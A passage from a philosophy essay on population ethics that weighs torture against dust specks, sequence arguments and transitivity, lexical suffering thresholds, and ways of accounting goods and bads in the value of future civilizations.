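The sequence argument starts with one person who is tortured for fifty years. Each step makes the pain 1 per cent less intense and multiplies the number of victims by 1,000. The argument doesn't require an exchange rate between torture and specks.

| Steps taken | Intensity of the pain | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 10<sup>300</sup> |
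| 500 | 0.7% | 10<sup>1500</sup> |
| 2,000 | About two billionths of the original | 10<sup>6000</sup> |

Each step seems to make things worse. For example, it is surely worse for a thousand people to suffer for fifty years at 99 per cent of the intensity than for one person to suffer at the full intensity. So the last outcome, in which 10<sup>6000</sup> people feel a barely perceptible discomfort, is worse than the torture.

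That discomfort still lasts fifty years, and a speck is over in an instant. But we can shorten the discomfort in the same way, by 1 per cent at a time, each time multiplying the number of victims by a thousand. Roughly 2,300 more steps bring it down to a fifth of a second. The victims then number fewer than 10<sup>13,000</sup>, which is tiny even compared with a tower of four threes. Yudkowsky himself argued by shortening the torture, starting from his belief that everyone would prefer one person's torture for fifty years to the torture of a googol people (10<sup>100</sup>) for fifty years minus one second.

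Two assumptions force the conclusion:

- Every step makes things worse.
- "Worse than" is transitive, so if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A.

The argument doesn't depend on any claims about happiness or about which acts are right. Nor does it need precise percentages, since any series of barely noticeable reductions would do. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture, but putting a hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse, and so on down to water that is only mildly uncomfortable.

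Applied to whole lives, this argument is a direct objection to Mogensen's torture premise, that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Anyone who accepts that premise and transitivity has to say that at least one step does not make things worse. There is further dispute about whether that step would have to be sharp and arbitrary.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues against the view that one ten-minute pain at a certain intensity is worse than any number of slightly milder pains. If we shorten the pain by a second but give it to 100,000 times as many people, the result seems worse. Repeating this gives an enormous number of one-second pains at the original intensity. Replacing each of these with an imperceptibly milder ten-minute pain also seems worse, because each victim suffers for 600 times as long. So someone who denies that enough milder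 pains would be worse than the original pain must also deny one of these steps, and each is at least as hard to deny.

### Giving up transitivity

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. He moved from the death to the headaches in steps, each replacing a harm with a smaller harm to more people. He also pointed out that most of us oppose speed limits low enough to save as many lives as possible, because they would inconvenience drivers. Critics can reply that each driver shares both the risk and the convenience, and that nobody picks out one person to die for the others, as we would if we chose to have one person tortured for the benefit of many.

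Larry Temkin (1996) and Stuart Rachels (1998) reached a different conclusion from similar sequences. Temkin compared two years of torture with one extra mosquito bite a month over an extremely long life. He thought the torture would be worse, no matter how many bites the long life contained. He also found it plausible that each small step from the torture to the bites makes things worse. Temkin and Rachels were therefore willing to give up the transitivity of "worse than".

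Temkin explains this by suggesting that what matters in a comparison may depend on what we are comparing. If two pains are nearly equal in intensity, how long they last or how many people feel them matters most, but if one is much more intense, intensity matters most. Each judgment in the sequence then seems reasonable, although together they form a circle.

The circle makes it difficult to choose because, if every outcome in the sequence is available, each is worse than some other. The torture is worse than the specks, and every later outcome is worse than the one before it. Someone who goes around the circle may also pay a penny for each apparent improvement and end up where they started, with less money.

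Bentham's Bulldog gives another argument for transitivity. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. One universe contains A and B, too far apart to affect each other, and a second universe contains B and C. If we match A with B and B with C, the first universe is better in both places. But if we match B with B and A with C, the second universe is better in one place and equal in the other. Someone who accepts all three rankings therefore has to deny that a universe is better when it is better in some places and worse in none.

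He also cites the philosopher Theron Pummer, who argues that giving up transitivity leaves part of the problem unsolved. If enough pains at one intensity can be worse than torture, but no number of pains at a slightly lower intensity can be, a tiny difference in intensity still has an enormous effect.

Giving up transitivity doesn't help defenders of a threshold much either. It lets them resist the sequence argument, but they lose Mogensen's proof of the threshold, which also relies on transitivity. They would then have to rely on direct judgments about torture, like those of Bergman and Vinding.

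### Replies in the 2007 debate

Some of Yudkowsky's readers said that a speck is too small to count, so any number of specks adds up to nothing. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had introduced the speck as the least bad thing that is still bad. If a speck counts for nothing, we can ask the same question about something slightly worse, such as a stubbed toe.

Others accepted that each speck is bad but denied that the total badness grows in proportion to the number of people. One reader suggested giving the second speck a quarter of the weight of the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so 3^^^3 specks would be less than twice as bad as one. These weights are hard to justify. The last person's speck feels just like the first person's, and it seems strange that it should matter far less just because other people have specks in their eyes too.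 The suggestion also violates separability.

A third reply resembles Scanlon's. In a later discussion, *revisiting torture vs dust specks*, one participant insists on considering people one at a time. The participant argues that each person ought to accept a speck to save a stranger from fifty years of torture, so nobody has a good complaint if we choose the specks. Another participant compares this reasoning to defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does what seems best individually and both end up worse off.

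An example from the 2007 debate shows how choosing the specks could go wrong. Suppose you face Yudkowsky's choice 10<sup>17</sup> times over fifty years. If you choose the specks every time, everybody gets about sixty million specks a second and is effectively blind. If you choose torture every time, 10<sup>17</sup> people are tortured, but they are a vanishingly small proportion of 3^^^3. Torture then seems the better choice, and Yudkowsky thought that an act that is wrong when repeated must be wrong when done once, unless repetition changes its effects.

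Repetition does change the effects here, because one speck is trivial but fifty years of blindness from repeated specks is comparable to torture. Someone who adds up only comparable claims can therefore choose specks in the single case and torture in the series. But they have to know how many such choices there will be, including other people's, before making the first one.

Other readers distrusted any answer because people are so bad at imagining large numbers. Yudkowsky thought this difficulty was also the main reason people chose the specks.

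### Tiny chances of torture

One defender of the torture answer asked whether each of the 3^^^3 people would rather have a dust speck in the eye for certain or a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of torture. People blink to keep dust out of their eyes, and one extra blink plausibly raises the chance of capture by a sadist by more than 1 in 3^^^3. So it seems that everyone would accept the risk of torture. If a lottery picks exactly one of them to be tortured, everyone would therefore prefer the lottery to a speck for each person.

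Bentham's Bulldog presents a related argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose we can either spare everyone on Earth a painful stubbed toe or take a 1 in N chance of preventing one person's torture. If N is large enough, sparing the toes seems better. If N galaxies that cannot affect one another each face this choice, sparing the toes in all of them seems better too. But taking the small chance in every galaxy would prevent one torture on average, so preventing enough stubbed toes is better than preventing torture.

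The argument so far compares sparing the toes with preventing one torture on average, since there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the N gambles prevents a torture. We can fix that by using 20N galaxies. The chance of preventing no torture falls to about two in a billion, and sparing the toes is still better in each galaxy.

Bergman would reject the first step, because he gives priority to avoiding even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophic suffering. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of priority would leave lesser concerns with no influence on what we do. He borrows a remark by the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. If that law had strict priority, some tiny chance of harm would settle every decision, and the robots would never show any sign of having other laws. Similarly,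 almost anything we do slightly changes somebody's chance of being tortured, so someone with Bergman's priorities should apparently never choose a restaurant for its food if the route to another is safer by one part in a trillion.

A defender of the threshold could ignore chances below a certain size, but enough ignored chances add up to a near certainty, as in the example with the galaxies. This seems to be the best argument for an Archimedean view, because it appeals to how nearly everyone already treats small risks.

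### From specks to happiness

So far the argument has only compared harms with other harms. A classical negative utilitarian can agree with Yudkowsky that the torture is better than the specks, because it involves less suffering in total. Choosing the torture therefore doesn't commit anyone to thinking that happiness can offset torture.

That conclusion needs a further premise, that some amount of happiness can offset a single speck. The argument then continues:

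1. For some number N, one person's torture is better than N specks. This is the conclusion of the sequence argument.
2. One speck together with some amount of happiness, *h*, is better than nothing. This is the further premise.
3. So N specks together with N times *h* are better than nothing. This follows from step 2 by separability and transitivity.
4. If we replace the N specks with the torture, the whole improves, by step 1 and separability.
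5. So the torture together with N times *h* is better than nothing.

Knutsson would reject step 2, because he thinks no experience rises above neutral. Lexical negative utilitarians also reject it, since for them happiness matters only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. Lexical threshold theorists can accept that happiness makes up for a speck, so they must reject step 1 or one of the structural principles. Separability fails if the value of happiness has a ceiling, and N times *h* may then be worth hardly more than *h*.

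Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that *some* amount of happiness would be enough, not that the one-victim civilization is better than nothing. The long sequence allows N to be as large as 10<sup>13,000</sup>, and a trillion minds could never supply that many moments of happiness. The required amount may be much smaller. If we guess that fifty years of torture is as bad as eight quadrillion specks, and that a second of happiness offsets a speck, about 260 million years of happiness would be enough. A trillion minds could supply that in a little over two hours each. Total utilitarians usually assume that the exchange rate is close to this more favourable estimate, but the sequence argument doesn't support that assumption, so they need other evidence or judgment for it.

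### Ord's case against the threshold

Ord combines the sequence and the further premise in a single argument against the lexical threshold view. He starts with a million people in extreme agony and reduces the agony in barely detectable steps until each person feels only a pinprick. If each level is only finitely many times as bad as the next, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinpricks. He then reduces the number of people from a million to one, and the agony is still only finitely many times as bad as the single pinprick that remains. Finally, he supposes that a happy year offsets one pinprick, and scales this up to an amount of happiness that outweighs the million people's agony.

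To resist, Ord thinks, a defender of the threshold must accept one of three strange claims:

- Some barely detectable increase in intensity makes suffering infinitely worse.
- One more pinprick, added to a certain number of others, makes things infinitely worse.
- There is some tiny amount of value that no amount of happiness could add to the world.

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a reply to Bergman, describes an especially odd consequence of the second claim. If enough small pains can add up to an amount that nothing offsets, then whether ice cream makes up for a poke with a paper clip could depend on whether anybody broke a leg 10,000 years ago or three galaxies away.

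Knutsson replies that Ord is the one who introduced infinity. Defenders of the threshold say that some suffering is worse than any number of certain lesser bads, and they need not say how many times worse. He also denies that the boundary must be sharp, just as nobody has to say exactly how many hairs separate bald people from the rest. He thinks Ord may have overlooked views on which the value of happiness has a ceiling but the scale of suffering has no jump. If happiness can never be worth more than a million units, it can offset suffering worth minus 500,000 but not suffering worth minus two million.

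Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) adds that Ord simply assumes real numbers represent value and we can add them up. That assumption already rules out a threshold, so Ord can't use it to refute one. Vinding also asks why we should trust the idea that many small bads add up to a large one more than we trust our judgments about torture.

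These replies succeed against Ord's wording, but they don't refute the sequence argument, which doesn't depend on infinity or real numbers. It relies only on the claims that each step is worse than the one before and that "worse than" is transitive. The appeal to vagueness may do better, but its defenders have to explain how every step can seem worse when the final outcome isn't worse than the first.

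### Trades that people accept

Ord's main objection is that every kind of negative utilitarianism can make everybody worse off. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness when they exercise, work hard or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, and these trades seem to improve their lives. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. A weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness counts this as a loss of 15 against a gain of 10, and so has to oppose the trade even though it benefits everybody.

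Knutsson doubts that the everyday examples are trades of this kind, since a healthy person may not suffer during a workout, and exercise prevents worse suffering later. Vinding replies that someone who gives suffering more weight can also hold that it affects a person's own welfare more, in which case the trade in Ord's example doesn't benefit anybody. He suggests felt intensity as the common scale, which would also answer Ord's complaint that weak negative utilitarians have no unit for comparing happiness and suffering. He adds that total utilitarians face a similar objection, because if people refuse intense suffering in exchange for a larger amount of pleasure, a total utilitarian has to think they should accept it.

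Examples like running for a bus have little force against the lexical threshold view, because the discomfort is far below the threshold. The difficult case is someone who knowingly accepts a period of suffering beyond the threshold, receives enormous bliss, and remains glad of the trade. Defenders of the view have to say that the trade made things worse, even though it affected nobody else.

Ord also suggests that negative utilitarianism may tempt us because we want to help the worst off or because we doubt that creating happy people is valuable. Like Mogensen, he thinks that a utopia built on the forced suffering of innocent people appalls us because of how its builders treat those people. As evidence, he points out that building the utopia would still seem wrong if it contained less suffering overall than the alternative.

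### A near-perfect paradise and a small hell

People who refuse to let happiness offset suffering also face an objection about pairs of worlds. One world is a paradise where a trillion people live in bliss, except that each of them once pricks a finger. The other is a small hell where ten people suffer torment all their lives and nobody else exists. If a life of torment is as bad as a billion pinpricks, the hell contains as much suffering as ten billion pinpricks and the paradise as much as a trillion. Classical negative utilitarians therefore have to rank the hell above the paradise. Lexical negative utilitarians do too, because they count happiness only when two worlds contain equal suffering, and these don't.

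Weak negative utilitarians avoid this result unless they give suffering enormous weight. The lexical threshold view avoids it too, since only the hell contains suffering beyond the threshold. But threshold views face a problem if each of the trillion people in paradise has eighty wonderful years and one minute of unbearable agony. This paradise contains a trillion minutes of agony, while a hell of 10,000 people who suffer such agony for eighty years contains about 420 billion. Vinding's aim of minimising such moments therefore implies that the hell is better. Mogensen's version does not, because it applies to whole lives, and every life in this paradise is well worth living.

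Mogensen's version has the same problem if the paradise contains two victims. If X in his definition is a single tortured person, then a world containing only that person is better than one that also contains a trillion flourishing minds and a second victim. This comparison does not raise the problem for a civilization with one victim, because that civilization is better than a world containing only its victim.

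Vinding's answer to Ord's case of the pricked thumb suggests how he might respond. He argues that the moment of pain is a real victim, and that it isn't obvious how pleasure at another moment can outweigh it. He also argues that the case invites status quo bias, as he says Mogensen's thought experiment does, because Ord asks us to destroy an existing utopia. He thinks total utilitarians face worse implications, since they would create any amount of extreme suffering to make enough very happy people even happier.

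The point about the status quo doesn't help here, because we can already imagine creating either the paradise or the hell from nothing. The remaining claim is that pleasure cannot outweigh a moment of pain, but few people will believe it firmly enough to create ten lives of torment to avoid a trillion pricked fingers. Everyone in the paradise has a far better life than anyone in the hell. In the comparison with two victims, defenders of a threshold can at least point to an additional person whose whole life is torture.

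## Views in between: heavy weights, separate accounts and higher goods

Someone can believe that extreme suffering matters vastly more than ordinary suffering and still believe that enough happiness could make up for it. Whether such a person should reject the one-victim civilization depends on how goods and bads combine. Total utilitarianism's simple sum is one alternative to a threshold, but there are others.

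### An enormous but finite weight

Suppose it takes a trillion years of bliss to offset one second of the worst pain. A trillion years is finite, so this view is still Archimedean. Even people who would turn down Bergman's offer of torture followed by bliss could hold it.

A trillion years is about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> seconds. If every mind in the one-victim civilization lives equally long, it therefore takes about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> flourishing minds to offset the victim. The civilization has only 10<sup>12</sup>, so it is worse than no successor, and it would still be worse with a million times as many.

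A much larger civilization could offset more victims. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that our descendants could ever affect 10<sup>22</sup> stars. They also describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people in our solar system. If every star supported that many happy minds, the total would be 10<sup>33</sup>, enough to offset about 30 trillion victims.

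A heavier weight would rule this out too. If those 10<sup>33</sup> minds stayed happy for ten trillion years, the civilization would contain 10<sup>46</sup> years of happiness. If one second of the worst pain needed 10<sup>50</sup> years of bliss to offset it, that second would outweigh everything good in the civilization's history. No real civilization can offset suffering that outweighs the greatest physically possible good, even if its badness is finite. A heavy enough weight therefore leads to the same verdict as a threshold for every civilization that could exist. Bergman similarly thinks that someone who would need an unimaginably large number of happy lives to justify an hour-long cluster headache has more in common with him than with someone who would need one happy month.

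The two views still disagree about risk. Suppose the worst suffering a civilization might contain is a thousand times as bad as the rest of the civilization is good. On the finite view, creating the civilization is worth the risk if the chance of that suffering is below about one in a thousand. Bergman would not accept any chance of it for the sake of happiness.

They also disagree in principle about whether enough milder harms can be worse than torture. If the weight is finite, enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, which contradicts Mogensen's torture premise. But the number of barely bad lives needed may be far larger than the universe could hold. This will reassure people who worry about acting on the conclusion, but not those who think it is false.

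The weight also has to rise steeply with the intensity of the pain. If every kind of suffering counted 10<sup>19</sup> times as much as happiness, a pinprick could disqualify a civilization almost as easily as torture could. A little evidence suggests that the scale of experience is steep. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of two is far smaller than 10<sup>19</sup>, and pleasure may have a steep scale as well. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect him of exaggerating, but they think that other kinds of minds might have far better experiences than ours. A weight on suffering that seems right when compared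 with human happiness might be too heavy when compared with theirs.

### Separate accounts for goods and bads

Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly ask how much could go wrong in a future that still achieved most of what is possible. They give extinction without a morally valuable successor a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. For example, a future has a value of 0.7 if getting it for certain is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5.

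On a total utilitarian view, a utopia confined to one solar system achieves almost nothing, because it leaves nearly all of the 10<sup>22</sup> stars unused. Total utilitarians should therefore much prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical. They can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the value of good things approaches a ceiling, so that the first happy star system adds much more than the billionth.

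The ceiling has to apply to the value our civilization adds, not to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so vast, and has so many other civilizations, that ours could change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so a ceiling on the total would make the view behave like total utilitarianism.

People who accept a ceiling then have to decide when to apply it. Let *g* be the amount of good in a civilization, *b* the amount of bad, and *v* the function that turns amounts into value. They can put goods and bads through the function separately and add the results:

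v(g) + v(−b).

Or they can subtract the bads from the goods first and put the difference through the function:

v(g − b).

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not commit to a particular function, but a simple one shows how the methods differ. In this example, x is the amount of good or bad, measured in star systems, and v(x) is x / (1 + x) for goods and −x / (1 + x) for bads. One happy star system then has half of the possible value, and no amount of good has a value above 1.

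| Good | Bad | Separately: v(g) + v(−b) | Jointly: v(g − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> − 1 | 1 | Just under 0.50 | Just under 1 |

The methods disagree about whether ten units of good with one of bad are better than five units of good alone. They disagree even more in the last row, where a civilization has filled all 10<sup>22</sup> stars and one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of it is bad. Its goods are worth almost exactly 1. Its bads amount to one star system's worth, so they cost a half, and the total is just below a half. By separate accounting, this civilization is not mostly great. As a share of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, one part in 10<sup>22</sup> is about four millionths of a cent. (They give an even smaller figure, apparently by mistake.)

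But a civilization can fall short of "mostly great" and still be much better than extinction. This civilization is about as good as a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, with a 50% chance of each. If the limits on goods and bads are equal, any civilization with more good than bad is better than extinction.

The one-victim civilization does well by this method. If a hundred billion happy minds count as one star system's worth, its trillion flourishing minds have a value of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the victim's life is a million times as bad as a flourishing life is good, it amounts to 0.00001 of a star system's worth and subtracts about 0.00001 from that value. The victim's life would have to be a trillion times as bad as a flourishing life is good to make the civilization no better than extinction, which is the same threshold a total utilitarian would give.

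As the civilization grows, its value rises and then falls, even if it keeps the same proportion of one victim to a trillion flourishing minds. At a hundred times the original size, its value rises to about 0.998. At 100,000 times, it has 100,000 victims, whose suffering adds up to one star system's worth, and its value falls to about a half. If it filled every star, its value would be barely above 0. Once the goods are near their ceiling, more happiness adds almost nothing, but more suffering keeps lowering the value because the bads are still far from theirs. A total utilitarian, by contrast, would welcome growth at any size.

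### If bads have no limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is any limit to how much bad things can matter. However bad a dystopia is, it seems that it could become twice as bad if it were much larger or its suffering were much worse. Suppose, then, that the value of good things is still capped at 1, but each star system's worth of bad things subtracts 1.

In that case, the civilization with one bad part in 10<sup>22</sup> is worth very slightly less than 0, so it *is* worse than extinction. With two bad parts, its value would be almost −1. Adding more goods could not make up for this, because goods can never be worth more than 1 in total. The one-victim civilization is worse than extinction if the victim's life is more than about 91 billion times as bad as a flourishing life is good. If the victim's life is only a million times as bad, the original civilization is still worth about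 0.91, but the version with 100,000 victims is worth just below 0.

This resembles a threshold, since enough suffering makes a civilization worse than nothing no matter how happy everyone else is. But it depends on the total amount of bad, so enough pinpricks would have the same effect as torture, and a small enough amount of torture would not disqualify anything. Knutsson suggested that Ord had overlooked views of this kind.

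Separate accounting also needs a unit for counting goods and bads. Each of Ajantaival's rollercoaster lives contains slightly more bliss than torment. If the unit is a life, each one adds a small good and no bad. If the unit is a moment, each life adds large amounts of both, and a civilization of a trillion such lives could be far worse than extinction.

### Objections to adding separately and jointly

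Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate accounting is the more natural method, but point out that it has very bad implications if bads have a lower limit. If that limit is −1, a world with a million star systems' worth of bad and no good already has a value of −0.999999, so even unlimited further suffering could lower it by only 0.000001. A hundredth of a star system's worth of good would add about 0.01. On this view, it is therefore better to add the good even if vastly more suffering comes with it.

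The problem disappears if there is no lower limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this version perhaps the least implausible of the views with a ceiling. They still describe it as "obsessively concerned with eliminating bads", but someone who thinks that the victim disqualifies the civilization may not see that as an objection.

Joint accounting is less strict, because a civilization can make up for large amounts of bad with larger amounts of good. But a lower limit is still a problem. In the world with a million star systems' worth of bad, the view implies that we should accept a coin toss in which heads adds any amount of further suffering and tails adds just enough good to cancel the suffering already there. The toss has an expected value of about −0.5, compared with almost −1 for leaving the world alone.

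Joint accounting still has a problem without the limit, because a tiny difference can be decisive. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, the whole future is as good as extinction. If we add a single happy star system, the future's value jumps to a half, and it counts as mostly great despite containing a million galaxies of misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much.

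The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a view that avoids this jump. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that approaches a ceiling. In the galaxies case, adding the happy star system leaves average welfare close to zero, so the value also stays close to zero. The one-victim civilization is very good on this view, because one victim in a trillion barely lowers the average. Like the other views with a ceiling, Ng's view violates separability.

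Under joint accounting without a lower limit, extinction can also be better than a future with a small risk of disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by valuing the worst feasible future at −10,000. If the best is worth 1, a 1 in 5,000 chance of the worst future, with the best one otherwise certain, is worse than extinction. Their last objection applies to every view that puts a ceiling on the difference our civilization makes. On such a view, one option can be better than another even when the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

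### Ranking higher goods first

Some philosophers keep separability by denying that the value of a life is a single number. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, calls his version lexical total utilitarianism. It ranks populations by the total of important things in their lives and uses the total of trivial things only to break ties.

Nebel doesn't say exactly what belongs in each category. The important things might include virtue, knowledge and friendship, and the trivial ones might be mild sensory pleasures. He supports the distinction with a comparison from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. One life lasts a million years and is full of love, knowledge and pleasure, while the other resembles an oyster's, with a faint consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. Nebel thinks it never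 could be, because it always scores zero for everything important.

Carlson's *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015) responds to theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that several plausible conditions on ranking populations contradict one another. According to Nebel, many of Arrhenius's arguments fail if welfare doesn't have the structure of ordinary numbers. Thornley credits Carlson and Nebel, among others, with showing how to avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up transitivity or separability. But he also cites later theorems of his own that still apply to these views.

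In the next table, each life's score is a pair of numbers, the first of which is for important things. An excellent life scores (1, 0), a mildly pleasant one (0, 1) and a mildly bad one (0, −1). The tortured life's score varies.

| Population | Total | Compared with nobody at all |
|---|---|---|
| One excellent life and 10<sup>100</sup> mildly bad ones | (1, −10<sup>100</sup>) | Better |
| A trillion excellent lives and one tortured life at (−1 million, 0) | (1 trillion − 1 million, 0) | Better |
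| A trillion excellent lives and one tortured life at (−2 trillion, 0) | (−1 trillion, 0) | Worse |
| Three trillion excellent lives and the same tortured life | (1 trillion, 0) | Better |
| 10<sup>100</sup> mildly pleasant lives and one tortured life at (−1, 0) | (−1, 10<sup>100</sup>) | Worse |

The first row contradicts Mogensen's outweighing premise, which blocks his proof of the threshold. Nebel gives a horrible life a negative score for important things, so enough excellent lives can offset any tortured one.

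The last row shows that if the trillion minds enjoy only mild pleasures, a single tortured life makes their civilization worse than nothing, and adding more such minds would not change that. So the verdict on the one-victim civilization depends on what its flourishing consists of. Friendship, scholarship and art could offset the victim's suffering in a way that mild contentment could not. Tännsjö's blissful robots are a harder case, since intense bliss might count as important. Nebel leaves room for views like John Stuart Mill's, on which some pleasures are of a higher kind than others.

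Torture could also go elsewhere in the scores. If we treated all pain as trivial because it is only a sensation, one excellent life would justify any number of tortured ones, which is absurd. If we gave torture a third score, ranked above the other two and never positive, no excellent life could offset it, and the scores would have the same structure as Bergman's pairs. Anyone who thinks excellent lives can offset torture has to argue that love and knowledge are important enough to be weighed against it, and people who side with Vinding will deny that they are.

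Lives that mix great goods with great evils raise another difficulty. Nebel discusses an example by Jesper Ryberg, in which each life contains an experience of Mozart's music and an operation without anaesthetic. If the good and the evil cancel out, each life scores zero for important things, so no number of these lives can be better than a population of excellent lives. That seems right, but it is still a problem that a life with 6 units of deep goods and 5 of terrible suffering scores the same as a life with 1 unit of deep goods and no suffering. Nebel can reply that his view adds scores only across lives, and leaves open whether terrible suffering spoils a life in a way that subtraction doesn't capture.

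### A less extreme version

Nebel rejects the simple ordering because it implies that one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones and one horrible life worse than any number of lives that are nearly worth living. He replaces it with a rule that has two limits, Δ for important things and δ for trivial ones. Population X is at least as good as population Y if and only if one of these holds:

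- X's important total is higher than Y's by more than Δ.
- X's important total is at least as high as Y's, and so is its trivial total.
- X's important total is higher and its trivial total lower, but the important gain divided by the trivial loss is greater than Δ/δ.

Suppose Δ is 100 and δ is 1,000. One excellent life with fewer than ten mildly bad lives is better than nothing. With ten or more mildly bad lives, the population is neither better than nothing, nor worse, nor equally good. But 101 excellent lives are better than nothing no matter how many mildly bad lives accompany them, so the outweighing premise still fails.

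The same limits apply to torture. It takes 101 tortured lives scoring −1 each to be worse than every number of mildly bad lives, but only one scoring −1 million. Even at that score, the one-victim civilization is better than nothing, because its important total is far above Δ.

Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for views of this kind. He adapts an example by Huemer in which we can give to one of two charities. One will certainly supply millions of people with a little anti-itch ointment, and the other has a small chance of freeing enslaved children. If any chance of freeing the children takes priority, we should fund the attempt however small the chance. If only certainty takes priority, the higher goods never affect a real decision. If priority begins at a particular probability, two charities could each fall just short of it but exceed it together, so we should fund both but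 neither alone.

Nebel calculates the expected total for each kind of score and applies his rule to the results. Under this rule, we must fund the attempt to free the children if its expected important gain is greater than Δ. If the gain is smaller and the ointment would help enough people, we may choose either charity. For a civilization of mildly pleasant lives with a one in a billion chance of a single tortured life at −1 million, the expected important loss is 0.001, well below Δ. If there are enough pleasant lives, the civilization is neither better nor worse than nothing, and Nebel's rule lets its designers choose whether to create it. On the simple ordering, it would be worse than nothing, however small the chance of torture.

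## Whether any threshold must be arbitrary

People who accept both a threshold and transitivity have to say that some small step from torture to trivial pain doesn't make things worse. Critics object that this step would have to be arbitrary, because the pains on either side of it are almost the same.

### The temperature sequence

In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) presents the objection with a sequence inspired by one of Tomasik's. It starts with someone who burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. At each step the temperature falls by 10 degrees and the burning lasts ten times as long.

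| Temperature | Time |
|---|---|
| 500°C | 1 day |
| 490°C | 10 days |
| 480°C | 100 days |
| … | … |
| 50°C | 10<sup>45</sup> days |

The critic disputes the claim that a day at 500 degrees is worse than any amount of being uncomfortably hot at 50 degrees. In a series of cases running from the first to the second, each step seems to make things worse. If every step does, the last case is worse than the first.

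A defender of the threshold could say that at some step, burning for ten times as long isn't enough to outweigh the drop in temperature. But the critic can make it a trillion times as long. So the defender has to say that at some temperature, a certain amount of burning is worse than *any* amount at 10 degrees less. The critic can also make the steps smaller. If each is a hundredth of a degree, the threshold might fall between 312.46 and 312.45 degrees.

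The location of such a threshold seems arbitrary, since nobody could say why it falls at one intensity of pain and not a slightly higher one. The size of the gap it creates is also hard to believe, because two nearly identical pains would differ in badness the way torture and discomfort do. A reply can answer the first objection without answering the second.

Vinding replies that the sequence relies on confusing a stimulus with the experience it causes. A 200-degree object that touches the skin for a split second may cause no suffering, while a long burn from a 100-degree iron rod causes a great deal. Someone who spent 10<sup>45</sup> days at 50 degrees would almost certainly come to feel much worse than uncomfortably hot. A defender can therefore accept that the last row is worse than the first and still hold that torture is worse than any number of moments of feeling uncomfortably hot.

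Vinding is right about the temperature sequence, but the critic can restate the objection in terms of experience. Suppose each step makes the pain itself slightly milder and gives it to more people, each for the same short time. Nobody's discomfort then builds up into agony, and the defender still has to find a step that doesn't make things worse.

### Vague boundaries and real breaks

Vinding favours a consent-based view, in which the threshold depends on the sufferer's state of mind. A pain of constant intensity may therefore be bearable at first and unbearable later.

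Vinding adds that "unbearable" is probably a matter of degree, with some suffering falling between perfectly bearable and completely unbearable. Inferring from the lack of a sharp line that the two extremes don't differ is the continuum fallacy. Someone can therefore hold that one instance of completely unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of perfectly bearable suffering without drawing a sharp line between them.

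This is a good answer to the complaint about location. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about size, because the comparison with baldness, which Knutsson used against Ord, fails there. A man who loses one hair becomes at most very slightly balder, and nothing important depends on whether we call him bald. A threshold determines whether a trillion happy lives can make up for one life of suffering. That is a large change even if we can't say where it happens. On one common account of vagueness, it is true that *some* hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, but not true of any particular hair. A defender who adopts that account has to admit that the sequence has a break somewhere.

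The threshold may mark a real break in suffering itself. Vinding cites the philosopher Justin Klocksiem (2016) for the view that there can be sharp steps between bearable and unbearable suffering. If pain changed in kind at a certain intensity, that would explain both where the threshold lies and how large the break is.

People's reactions to heat do change abruptly. One reader of Bergman's essay pointed out that we can tolerate water at 35 degrees for a very long time, but our tolerance falls rapidly above about 40 degrees, where the nerve endings that detect painful heat begin to fire. This break is in how pain responds to temperature rather than between one pain and another. As the water gets hotter, more nerve endings fire, and fire more often, so the pain may well increase gradually. Torture and discomfort feel different in kind, but many gradual changes could add up to the same difference,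 so the feeling isn't evidence of a sharp break.

### What a finite sequence forces

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, work out how large the break has to be. They write about goods, but their results apply equally to bads, for which the relations are:

- **Strong inferiority:** a single instance of one bad is worse than any number of instances of another.
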